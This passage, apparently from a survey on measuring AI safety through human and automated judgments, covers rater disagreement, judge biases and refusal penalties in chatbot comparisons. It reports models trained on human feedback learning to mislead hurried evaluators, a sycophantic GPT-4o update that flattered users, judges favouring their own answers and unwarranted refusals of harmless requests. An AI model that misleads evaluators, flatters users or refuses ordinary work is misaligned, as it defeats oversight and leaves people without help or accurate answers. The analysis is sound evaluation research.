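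Uneven difficulty also makes the fourfold estimate too low. Suppose raters always recognise the better response in 26% of the pairs and guess on the rest. They agree 63% of the time, since they match on all the easy pairs and half of the hard ones. But if the better policy's advantage is the same on easy and hard pairs, the margin shrinks to 26% of its true size instead of 51%. For a given level of agreement among equally accurate raters, the equal-difficulty formula gives the smallest possible shrinkage.

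Shared mistakes are worse because they can reverse the winner while agreement stays high. Suppose policy A gives the safer response in 65 of 100 pairs, but in 25 of those every rater prefers the rival's response because it is more fluent and none of them notices its dangerous error. If the raters judge every other pair correctly, they agree perfectly but choose A only 40 times. The formula would then put their accuracy at 100%, and adding raters from the same group would make the wrong result look more certain.

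Bai and colleagues found an example of this kind of mistake in their preference model, which they had trained on crowdworkers' choices. They gave it two responses to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a polished explanation with subtle factual errors. The model scored the second much higher. Crowdworkers might not have chosen it, because the researchers had written both responses and had trained the model only on text by language models. But the researchers did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking.

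Raters without specialist knowledge are also likely to make the same mistakes as each other. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowdworkers could always tell how harmful a set of instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine was. An expert who checks some of the answers can find shared mistakes that measuring agreement among the raters can't reveal.

If no right answer exists, q has no meaning. Two raters who weigh the harm of a refusal differently may both judge perfectly by their own standards. Correcting their win rate for error would then imply a consensus that they don't have.

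### More raters or more prompts

A test with a budget of 250 human judgments could collect one vote on each of 250 prompts or five votes on each of 50, two of the designs that *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) simulated. For estimating a win rate, the 250 prompts are usually the better choice. If B is the total number of judgments and k is the number of votes per prompt, the variance of the win rate is

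Var = (σ² + kτ²) / B

Here σ² is the variation among votes on the same prompt, and τ² is the variation between prompts in the share of votes that policy A would receive. With B fixed, the variance is smallest when k is 1. A second vote on the same prompt reduces only the noise from raters, while a vote on a new prompt also reduces the noise from the choice of prompts.

Taking a majority vote on each prompt doesn't reverse this conclusion. If each rater is right with probability 0.755, the majority of five is right about 90% of the time, so a true win rate of 65% appears as 62%, compared with 57.7% from single votes. But with only 50 prompts, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the lead is about 1.8 standard errors. With single votes on 250 prompts, the lead is smaller but about 2.4 standard errors, which is stronger evidence that the policies differ.

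Repeated votes are more attractive when new prompts are expensive. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as one judgment, the most efficient number of votes per prompt is

k = √( c σ² / τ² )

When raters agree 63% of the time and the policies win about equally often, σ² is about 0.185 and τ² about 0.065. If a specialist's attack prompt costs as much as four judgments, the best number of votes per prompt, k, is 3.4, so three would be sensible. Three votes also reduce the chance that one rater's mistake decides whether a response is reported to the developers as a failure.

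*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) provides the best evidence for using more raters per item. It analyzed two datasets, DICES and Toxicity, using a bootstrap that models variation among raters as well as items. Including the variation among raters raised the p-values. Collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to regain statistical significance, especially with measures sensitive to the whole distribution of ratings.

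This result is consistent with the variance formula because estimating a win rate requires only one vote per prompt, while measuring how opinions on a response are distributed requires several votes on that response. The study also had to sample repeatedly from limited pools of raters, which it describes as an imperfect substitute for very large annotation projects.

Researchers can often get the benefits of both designs by collecting one vote on most prompts and several on a random subset, which is enough to estimate agreement and find confusing instructions. They should also record who cast each vote, because otherwise they can't tell whether the disagreements come from a few careless people or from raters in general.

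### Automated judges as one more rater

If an automated judge makes mistakes independently of people, the formula for two raters with different accuracies applies to it too, and this limits how often it can agree with them. If human raters are right on 75.5% of pairs, even a perfect judge would agree with them on only 75.5%.

A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If people are right 75.5% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, each person agrees with the judge on about 70% of pairs and with another person on 63%. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A judge that shares people's mistakes could produce the same pattern, so high agreement alone doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

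*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research in which strong LLM judges agreed with people over 80% of the time on general chat. Safety studies usually measure agreement on labels for single responses. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. GPT-4o agreed with them at an average kappa of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", raised kappa only to 0.67, which is weak support for *IndicSafe*'s suggestion that many of the disagreements were borderline cases.

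*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two automated judges with three people on 80 examples. Kappa between judges and people was 0.74 for whether a final response was unsafe and 0.71 for the reasoning that preceded it. On every measure, the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. However, with 80 examples, the kappa for a single pair of raters would have a margin of error of about 0.15, which is too large to distinguish a slightly better judge from a slightly worse one.

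Studies sometimes measure an automated judge's agreement with people differently from people's agreement with one another. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), which tested how well chatbots adapt to what a user knows, reported an average agreement (AC2) of 0.72 among people and 0.79 between people and the judge. But it compared people with one another individually, and compared the judge with their combined score. Combining the scores removes some of the noise, which would raise the judge's agreement even if the judge were no more accurate than one person.

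A judge may also rank training methods correctly overall and still mislabel individual responses. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and three people assess the same responses from three training methods. GPT-5.1 and the people both put the new method first on every measure, and their refusal rates for each method differed by at most two percentage points. But on correctness, the people rated the simplest method above the second-best one (3.92 against 3.88 out of 5), while GPT-5.1 ranked them the other way around. The study counted a response as a refusal unless all three people agreed that it wasn't one, so every disagreement raised the human refusal rate.

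OpenAI used both automated graders and clinicians to assess its October 2025 update on sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model's mental health score from the automated graders rose from 0.273 to 0.926, which means the share of failing responses fell by about 90%. The clinicians found a 39% reduction in the same area, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with the previous version of GPT-5. The different baselines or lenient automated graders could explain the gap. Neither of OpenAI's documents reports how often the graders and clinicians agreed, which would help settle the question.

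### Where automated judges go wrong

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different automated judges often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A single agreement figure for a mixed set of prompts can therefore hide poor performance in the area a developer cares about.

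Judges also have trouble with the cautious partial answers that newer safety training encourages. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) ran three variants of a judge's instructions on about 2.5 million responses. The three verdicts were unanimous for 80.2% of responses that complied with the request, 62.3% of refusals, and only 48.3% of responses that redirected the user to something safe. The judges saw each response without the request, which probably made the task harder. These figures measure only consistency, and consistent judges can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes earlier work in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that matched people's ratings poorly.

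The choice of judge can even change which model wins a comparison. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight methods of scoring harm to identical outputs from two models under two kinds of attack. The attacks' measured success rate depended on the scoring method and its cutoff, and in one comparison these choices changed which model looked more robust. The test used English prompts from a single dataset, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

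*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, lists judges' biases towards responses in certain positions, longer responses, and responses from the judge's own model family. Swapping the order of the responses can balance out position bias but not length bias. A refusal is usually shorter than an answer that complies, so a judge that favours length could reward the less safe policy.

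Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues measured the third bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order and without names. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places.

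In a ranking of eight, each place gained means beating one more of the seven competitors. A shift of 1.22 places therefore adds about 17 percentage points to a model's average win rate, enough to raise it from 50% to 67%. The shift was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, or about 8 to 9 points. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly weakened the bias, so hiding the names doesn't solve the problem. The judges assessed general medical quality, and the bias could be larger or smaller for safety alone.

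Collecting more automated votes doesn't reduce this bias. With 100,000 independent comparisons, the margin of error from sampling is 0.3 points, but a 17-point bias would remain. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Developers can also exclude any judge related to one of the competing models, which removes the conflict of interest.

A more thorough remedy is to have people review a random sample of the pairs. Researchers take the human win rate on the sample, then adjust it for the difference between the judge's win rate on the sample and on all the pairs. The judge's bias towards one policy cancels out if it is the same in both.

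*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for the number of human reviews needed when an LLM judge also labels pairs, and points out that the judge can be useful without agreeing closely with people. When the judge has labelled far more pairs than people have, the saving in human reviews is roughly R², the square of the correlation between the judge's votes and the human votes. In an evenly matched contest, 80% agreement gives a correlation of 0.6 and a saving of 36%, which would reduce 1,051 human judgments to about 673. At 63% agreement, the saving is only about 7%. The method treats the human reviews as the standard and makes no allowance for inconsistent raters, so it can't correct the reviewers' own mistakes.

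## Disagreement that reflects different views of harm

Clearer instructions and more votes can reduce raters' mistakes, but they can't settle sincere disagreement about what counts as harm. When raters hold different views, the winning model depends on which raters the researchers choose.

### Telling error from a difference of view

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or human error, and "signal" if it comes from the nature of the task. It defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, which is little help when people dispute whether a true label exists. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) more usefully defines noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's real judgment, so a rater who disagrees with others is not necessarily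 wrong.

Researchers can look for such mismatches by showing a rater the same pair of responses twice. Let s be the share of pairs on which raters repeat their own earlier choice, and a the share on which two different raters agree. If raters sometimes record the wrong choice at random, the share of pairs on which their real views match, c, satisfies

2a − 1 = (2s − 1)(2c − 1)

Suppose two raters agree on 63% of pairs and each repeats 80% of their own choices. Then c, the share of pairs they would agree on if neither made mistakes, is about 72%, so they would still disagree on about 28%. If each repeated only 63% of their own choices, c would be 100%, and error would explain all the disagreement.

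The calculation overstates the consistency of raters who remember their first answer, and it makes raters who sincerely change their minds look careless. Someone who always clicks the same button without reading gets a perfect consistency score, so researchers also need to check how long raters take.

Comparing groups gives a different kind of evidence, because random mistakes shouldn't line up with age or race. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divide the agreement within a group by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means membership makes no difference. To test a higher ratio, they shuffle the demographic details among the raters many times, keeping each person's ratings together, and count how often the shuffled data give a ratio at least as extreme.

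*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to safety ratings of AI-generated images by 630 people. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.38 for Black raters from Gen Z, both statistically significant. But the average agreement within groups was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement, so group membership did not explain most of the disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may still have been sincere, since people of the same age and race can hold different views.

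### The DICES data

Most studies collect three to five labels per item, too few to compare groups of raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports far more. Raters read conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and judged its last reply. In one part of the data, 123 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. The other part has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

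In the 350-conversation part, a rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" 2% of the time on each question would rate about 28% of perfectly safe conversations as unsafe, if the errors were independent. The 33% of ratings that were unsafe therefore probably include some noise, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating it from sincere disagreement needs more work.

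A majority label can hide disagreement between groups of raters. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Only 36% of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, too few for a majority, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the reference.

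The gap of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27, so chance is unlikely to explain it if this conversation is considered alone. But Homan and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and chance would produce a few racial gaps this large among 350 conversations. Finding out whether race matters in general requires analyzing all the ratings together.

### Partial pooling and small groups

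Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters and 1,340 conversations with a multilevel model that gives each rater and each conversation a separate starting level, then adds effects for race, gender, age and education. The starting levels account for raters who call almost everything unsafe and conversations that offend almost everyone.

Multilevel models can estimate these levels by partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average. The same method works for groups of raters. In its simplest form,

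estimate = w × (group's average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of raters in the group, σ is the spread among raters within a group, and τ is the spread among the groups' true averages. Suppose raters overall call 33% of conversations unsafe, but the raters in one group call 53% unsafe. If σ is 20 percentage points and τ is 5, w is 0.38 for a group of 10 and 0.86 for a group of 100. The model's estimate is then 41% for the small group and 50% for the large one. This prevents a few strict raters from making a whole population look unusual. But if a small group really is unusual, the model will understate the difference until researchers recruit more of its members.

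Homan and colleagues pooled the levels of individual raters and conversations but made only weak prior assumptions about demographic effects, so the estimates for small groups remained extreme and very uncertain. Among the 10 Indigenous raters, those with no education beyond high school had an estimated 3.12 times the odds of White raters of calling a conversation unsafe, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference.

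Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on safety ratings after controlling for raters' other characteristics, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters also responded more strongly to severity than White raters did. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts had judged benign to 53% for those judged extreme, while the increase for White raters was 11 points.

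These results call for caution. Homan and colleagues note that the models with combinations of characteristics predicted ratings about as well as the simpler ones. They also contradict themselves about age. In one passage they report fewer "safe" ratings from older raters, but in the discussion they say that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe".

### The same conversations four months later

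The ratings of the 990 conversations came from two rounds, four months apart. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, recruited 96 raters for each round, and 40 of them judged each conversation on 24 safety questions. They report that 19 people took part in both rounds. Homan and colleagues give 13, but only 19 fits the dataset's total of 173 different raters.

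The raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. If opinion is evenly divided, a panel of three will still be unanimous one time in four, and its label will look certain.

Of the 19 raters who returned, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least 10 times, and one did so 3,199 times. A rater could have repeated at most 24,750 answers (990 conversations with 25 questions each, including one about comprehensibility), so that person changed at least 12.9% of their repeated answers. Ten changes could be a negligible share of a rater's repeated answers.

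American raters agreed with each other more than Indian raters did, and women agreed with each other more than men did. The Indian raters may have held more varied views, or they may have found the task less clear. The study's abstract also reports significant differences between the two recruitment platforms, but its results section reports that these were not statistically significant. All the group results come from the second round, so the study doesn't show whether the same patterns appeared in the first.

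Later research has also found a lot of disagreement within groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, though given the statistical model, the figure probably refers to odds. But agreement on toxicity was low within every gender, racial and political group they compared, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44. *PluriHarms* (2026), which asked Americans to judge prompts instead of responses, found that methods tailored to individual raters predicted judgments of harm better than methods based on a consensus.

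Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping disagreement in the training data. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. However, some of the benefit may have come from having about three times as many examples, since the 1,761 responses had 5,475 individual ratings.

### Comparing whole models across populations

Different views of single responses matter most to a developer if they change which model wins. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk with 21 models, often about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia,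 and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

Some of this movement is probably chance, since random samples of 100 participants barely separated the top ten models. Ranks also changed with the topic, so people in different regions may have preferred different models partly because they asked about different things. But Kirk and colleagues found that people still disagreed about the answers when their prompts were almost identical, such as prompts about whether God exists.

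Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. They used samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. In the American sample, a panel of 100 White participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of 100, but worse for people who were not White. When the most popular model appeared with three others, it was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time. *PRISM-X* (2026) reused the PRISM data to study training models for individual users, which would avoid having to choose one winner.

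The largest of these studies is HUMAINE, a project by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, and then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of five questions.

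Age divided participants more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Chance accounts for part of these averages because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But chance affects all three averages, so it doesn't obviously explain why the one for age is larger.

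HUMAINE gives much weaker evidence about safety. Participants declared a tie on 65% of the "Trust, Ethics & Safety" questions, compared with 10% when asked for an overall winner. The project's 119,890 judgments come to about 24,000 comparisons, or an average of 63 for each of the 378 pairs of models. Only about 22 of those 63 produced a winner on safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been equally safe or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. The second explanation seems likely, because most participants were looking for information, on subjects such as health, sport and cooking. The researchers recommend more specialised scenarios for safety, which red teaming provides.

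### When the winner depends on the weights

Suppose policy A beats policy B in 60% of comparisons in group 1 and 40% in group 2. If group 1 has weight v, A's overall win rate is 0.6v + 0.4(1 − v), or 0.4 + 0.2v.

| Weight of group 1 | A's overall win rate | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | −28 |
| 45% | 49% | −7 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 54% | 28 |

Unless the weights are set deliberately, they depend on how many judgments each group happens to contribute. Suppose a test collects 700 independent judgments from group 1 and 300 from group 2, although group 1 is only 45% of the population. Counting every judgment equally gives A a win rate of 54% with a margin of error of 3.1 points, which appears to be a significant win. Weighting the groups by their share of the population gives 49% with a margin of 3.5 points, so there is no clear winner. The margin is wider because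 the 300 judgments from group 2 now carry more than half the weight. The 20-point difference between the groups has a margin of 6.6 points, so it is much better established than either overall result.

HUMAINE uses this kind of demographic weighting inside its rating model. Each language model has an overall strength, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The adjustments are partially pooled, so a small group can't move them far without strong evidence. Petrova and colleagues then average the adjustments using census weights and multiply the total by 1/√3, which keeps the three characteristics combined on the same scale as a single one. They add the result to the model's overall strength. If people over 55 make up 40% of adults and their adjustment for a model is −0.2, they contribute −0.08 before the scaling.

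Weighting by age can't correct for a characteristic that nobody recorded. For example, older people who take paid online studies may be more comfortable with chatbots than other people their age. Census proportions may also be the wrong target. A developer could reasonably weight people by how much they use the product, which might favour the young, or by how much a failure would hurt them. Publishing the win rate for each group lets readers apply their own weights. It also helps reveal when groups with different preferences have produced a cycle among three or more policies.

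### Whose judgment should count

A written policy gives trained raters a single standard that other people can read, criticise and apply to next year's model, whereas two crowds recruited a year apart may have different ideas of harm. However, raters who follow a policy faithfully will miss any harm it omits. In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, raters trained on safety policies called 25% of the images safe when a more diverse group found them harmful. This disagreement was especially common for images involving bias. The study may exaggerate the gap, because it used the higher of each diverse rater's two scores, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others.

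In the DICES data, by contrast, Google's safety experts were stricter than the crowd. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority label with the label from these experts, who write the guidelines for raters. The experts but not the crowd called 30% of the conversations unsafe, while the crowd but not the experts called 4% unsafe. Policy specialists are therefore not always stricter or always more lenient than the public.

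The case for asking a representative public rests on fairness, because chatbots affect many people who had no part in writing their rules, and a representative sample gives each of them an equal chance to be heard. In simulations by Kirk and colleagues, large representative panels mostly made better choices for the population than small or narrow ones. But an equal vote, like any win rate, ignores how severe a harm is, so a majority can outvote a minority who would be seriously harmed.

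That danger is a reason to ask the people most exposed to the harm. They may recognise a threat that others miss, as many Black raters did in the lynching conversation, and they would suffer the consequences of a mistake. But somebody has to decide who belongs to the exposed group and who speaks for it. Seven of the 23 Black raters did not call that conversation unsafe, so a small panel drawn from them could have reached either verdict. For some harms, such as instructions for a biological weapon, almost everyone is exposed, so exposure is no basis for choosing one panel over another.

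Domain experts have the strongest claim to settle disputes about facts, because people who don't know the answer can't discover it by voting. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians gave even their favourite model a failing mark for accuracy in 18.4% of ratings, and many patients would have had no way to notice those errors. The main objection is that expertise doesn't settle questions of value. A toxicologist can estimate how often people would misuse a warning about mixing two drugs, but that estimate doesn't determine whether the risk justifies withholding the warning from everyone who needs it.

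## Whether the preferred model is the safer one

A developer can be wrong to conclude that the preferred model is the safer one, even with a large sample, careful raters and a win-rate interval well above 50%. The conclusion depends on three premises that more votes can't make true: raters chose on the basis of safety, they were able to see the harm in what they read, and the tested prompts resemble the situations in which the model could do damage.

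### Refusals lose votes

Public votes give the clearest evidence that people often choose on something other than safety. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch distinguishes ethical refusals, where the model declines a task as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, from technical refusals, where it declines because it lacks the information or ability. In a disclaimer, the model raises one of these concerns but attempts the task anyway. Pasch used 3,500 hand-labelled responses to train and test a program that then sorted the rest. The program matched the hand labels on 88% of the test responses, which were not used in training.

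| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Pasch's main result is that ethical refusals had a win rate of 8%, compared with 36% for normal answers, when ties count as non-wins. Excluding ties, the rates are 14% and 52%, and the 14% rate puts refusals about 320 rating points behind their opponents. Counting ties as half-wins reduces that deficit to about 160 points. When an ethical refusal faced a normal answer, it won only 4% of the votes.

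Some of this penalty is probably for not answering. After adjusting for the two models and the length and relevance of their responses, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. The two kinds of refusal follow different kinds of prompt, so the 16-point difference is only a rough measure of how much voters dislike being refused on moral grounds.

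Voters were a little more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was plainly risky. On prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, these refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% on other prompts. Pasch also gives results by type of harm, but at least some of them are probably copying errors, because the percentages for sexual content and violence are identical, and so are those for two categories of illicit activity.

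A penalty for refusing hardly affects a general leaderboard, but it can decide the result on a set of dangerous prompts, where caution matters most. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one refuses some prompts that the other answers, and its refusals win 10% of the decisive votes. If those prompts make up 3% of the test, the cautious model wins 48.8% of all votes and trails by 8 rating points. If they make up half the test, it wins 30% and trails by 147 points.

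### Toxic responses that win

In *EVALTREE*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern while looking for individual models' weaknesses. They sorted Chatbot Arena's prompts into a tree of increasingly specific skills and calculated Elo scores for 64 models on each branch. On a branch about ethical communication in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much smaller and less capable models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of this branch's prompts as toxic, compared with 4.7% of the whole dataset.

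The researchers then looked at pairs in which the tool had flagged only one response as toxic. The other was often a refusal. Across the dataset, 50.89% of the votes went to the toxic response and 28.02% to the non-toxic one, while 21.09% were ties. Excluding ties, the toxic response won about 64% of the time.

On the sensitive-topics branch, the toxic response won 86.84% of the votes, and the non-toxic one won less than 3%. These percentages match 33 and 1 out of 38, so the result may come from as few as 38 votes. In that case, the 95% interval for the toxic response's share would run from about 73% to 94%. Zeng and colleagues found this branch by searching for places where strong models ranked unexpectedly low, so it is a deliberately extreme example. The figure for the whole dataset is a better guide to how people usually vote.

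### What the voters were asked

Chatbot Arena voters were not asked about safety. Someone who asks for a crude joke and gets one has good reason to vote for it, but the vote doesn't show that they considered the joke harmless, or thought about harm at all. The label "toxic" also describes the text rather than its effects, so it may apply to an insult requested for a comic sketch even if the insult hurts nobody.

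Many of the refusals were probably unwarranted. In Pasch's data, the moderation tool raised no flag on 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusing to help with a video game protects almost no one, so a voter can reasonably judge the model that helps to be the better assistant. The share of unwarranted refusals may be well below 70%, since the tool misses some toxic text and a model can be right to refuse a politely worded request.

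This reply is correct about the votes, but it confirms the main point that votes can't show which model is safer if voters were not judging safety. It also leaves open whether asking voters directly about safety would be enough to separate their judgment from how much they like the response.

### Styles of refusal

An experiment on refusal styles suggests that asking people directly about safety would not completely separate it from preference. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States make a series of requests while imagining an innocent or malicious motive for each. A participant might ask for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to find material to use against a particular group. The chatbot responded in one of five ways: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a vague partial answer, or a full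 answer. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 evaluations in total.

People liked full answers best, whatever motive they had been assigned. Partial answers came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. The type of response also strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for motive. Raters asked about safety may likewise give an answer some credit for satisfying them.

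Zheng and colleagues call it concerning that participants preferred full answers when pretending to have malicious motives, but their experiment couldn't test whether people like harmful answers. They had worded every request neutrally and screened every response for harmful content, so participants were choosing only between harmless responses.

Raters may have preferred partial answers partly because they did not notice a refusal. The researchers defined a partial answer as one that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no notice that anything has been left out. A developer who trained a model to win such comparisons could end up with one that is less open about what it withholds, which matters to users who need to know that an answer is incomplete.

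Giving reasons for refusals helps only to a limited extent. In Nahar, Lee and colleagues' *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), 599 people each rated 18 answers to factual questions. Some chatbots refused two of the questions and others refused four, always for lack of reliable information and never for safety. When chatbots refused two questions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they refused four, the increase was from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants rated the cautious chatbots' remaining answers as no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused.

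If safety refusals work the same way, their wording will matter less as a model refuses more often. In Pasch's data, an increase of one standard deviation in the length of ethical refusals raised their win rate by 9 percentage points. Two models that withhold the same dangerous information can therefore get different win rates because one writes longer refusals.

Automated judges tend to have the opposite bias, so they don't solve the problem. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, with no such gap for technical refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often ranked partial answers last, which people liked best after full answers. Replacing human voters with such a judge could reverse a ranking without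 making it a better measure of safety.

### Whether users stay after a refusal

Besides votes, another sign of how people react to a refusal is whether they send another message, which Kireyev (2026) measured in *RAW*. Kireyev compared conversations in which a model refused a prompt with ones in which it answered an almost identical prompt. In public chat logs, for example, the open model Vicuna-13B both refused and fulfilled the same request for a more violent version of a gangster's speech. Simply comparing all refusals with all other responses would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the response.

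Kireyev compared users who had sent similar prompts with similar moderation scores, only some of whom had been refused. The data covered 15 models, some of them in more than one collection of conversations. Of the 13 combinations of model and collection with precise enough estimates, seven showed that a refusal significantly lowered the chance of the user sending another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for prompts and moderation scores changed the estimates for some models a great deal. For Koala-13B, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3.

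The penalty for refusing also depended on who was using the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a collection with more risky prompts, so a developer can't treat a penalty measured on one site as a fixed property of the model.

Kireyev points out that Pasch's study made no causal adjustment. The head-to-head votes need less adjustment because both models respond to the same prompt. Votes and continued conversations also measure different things. A user may leave satisfied after a complete answer but stay to argue after a refusal. In one collection of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal either repeated the request or escalated it. A company could count those messages as engagement, but they are hardly evidence that the user preferred the refusal.

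### Harm that raters can't see

Raters who try to judge safety can still miss harm. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, presumably because a link looks like a source to a rater who doesn't click on it. Errors in a drug dose or a legal deadline are harder to find, and the rater may have no practical way to check them.

Training on human judgments can make this problem worse by rewarding whatever convinces the judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered questions about long texts or solved programming problems. After training with human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

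People with more time might have caught more of these errors, so the exact figures apply only to hurried judgments. But crowdworkers and public voters are usually in a hurry. If a developer trains one of two models this way and then asks similar people to compare them, the trained model can win partly because its mistakes have become harder to spot.

People may prefer a false answer to a refusal even when they notice the error. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, at roughly 3.1 against 3.9 out of 5. Their satisfaction with false answers was about 0.75 points lower than with true ones, but roughly 1.6 points higher than with refusals. A comparison based on satisfaction would therefore favour a model that guesses over one that declines to answer. This would be a problem for a medical chatbot, because a plausible guess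 can do more harm than no answer.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

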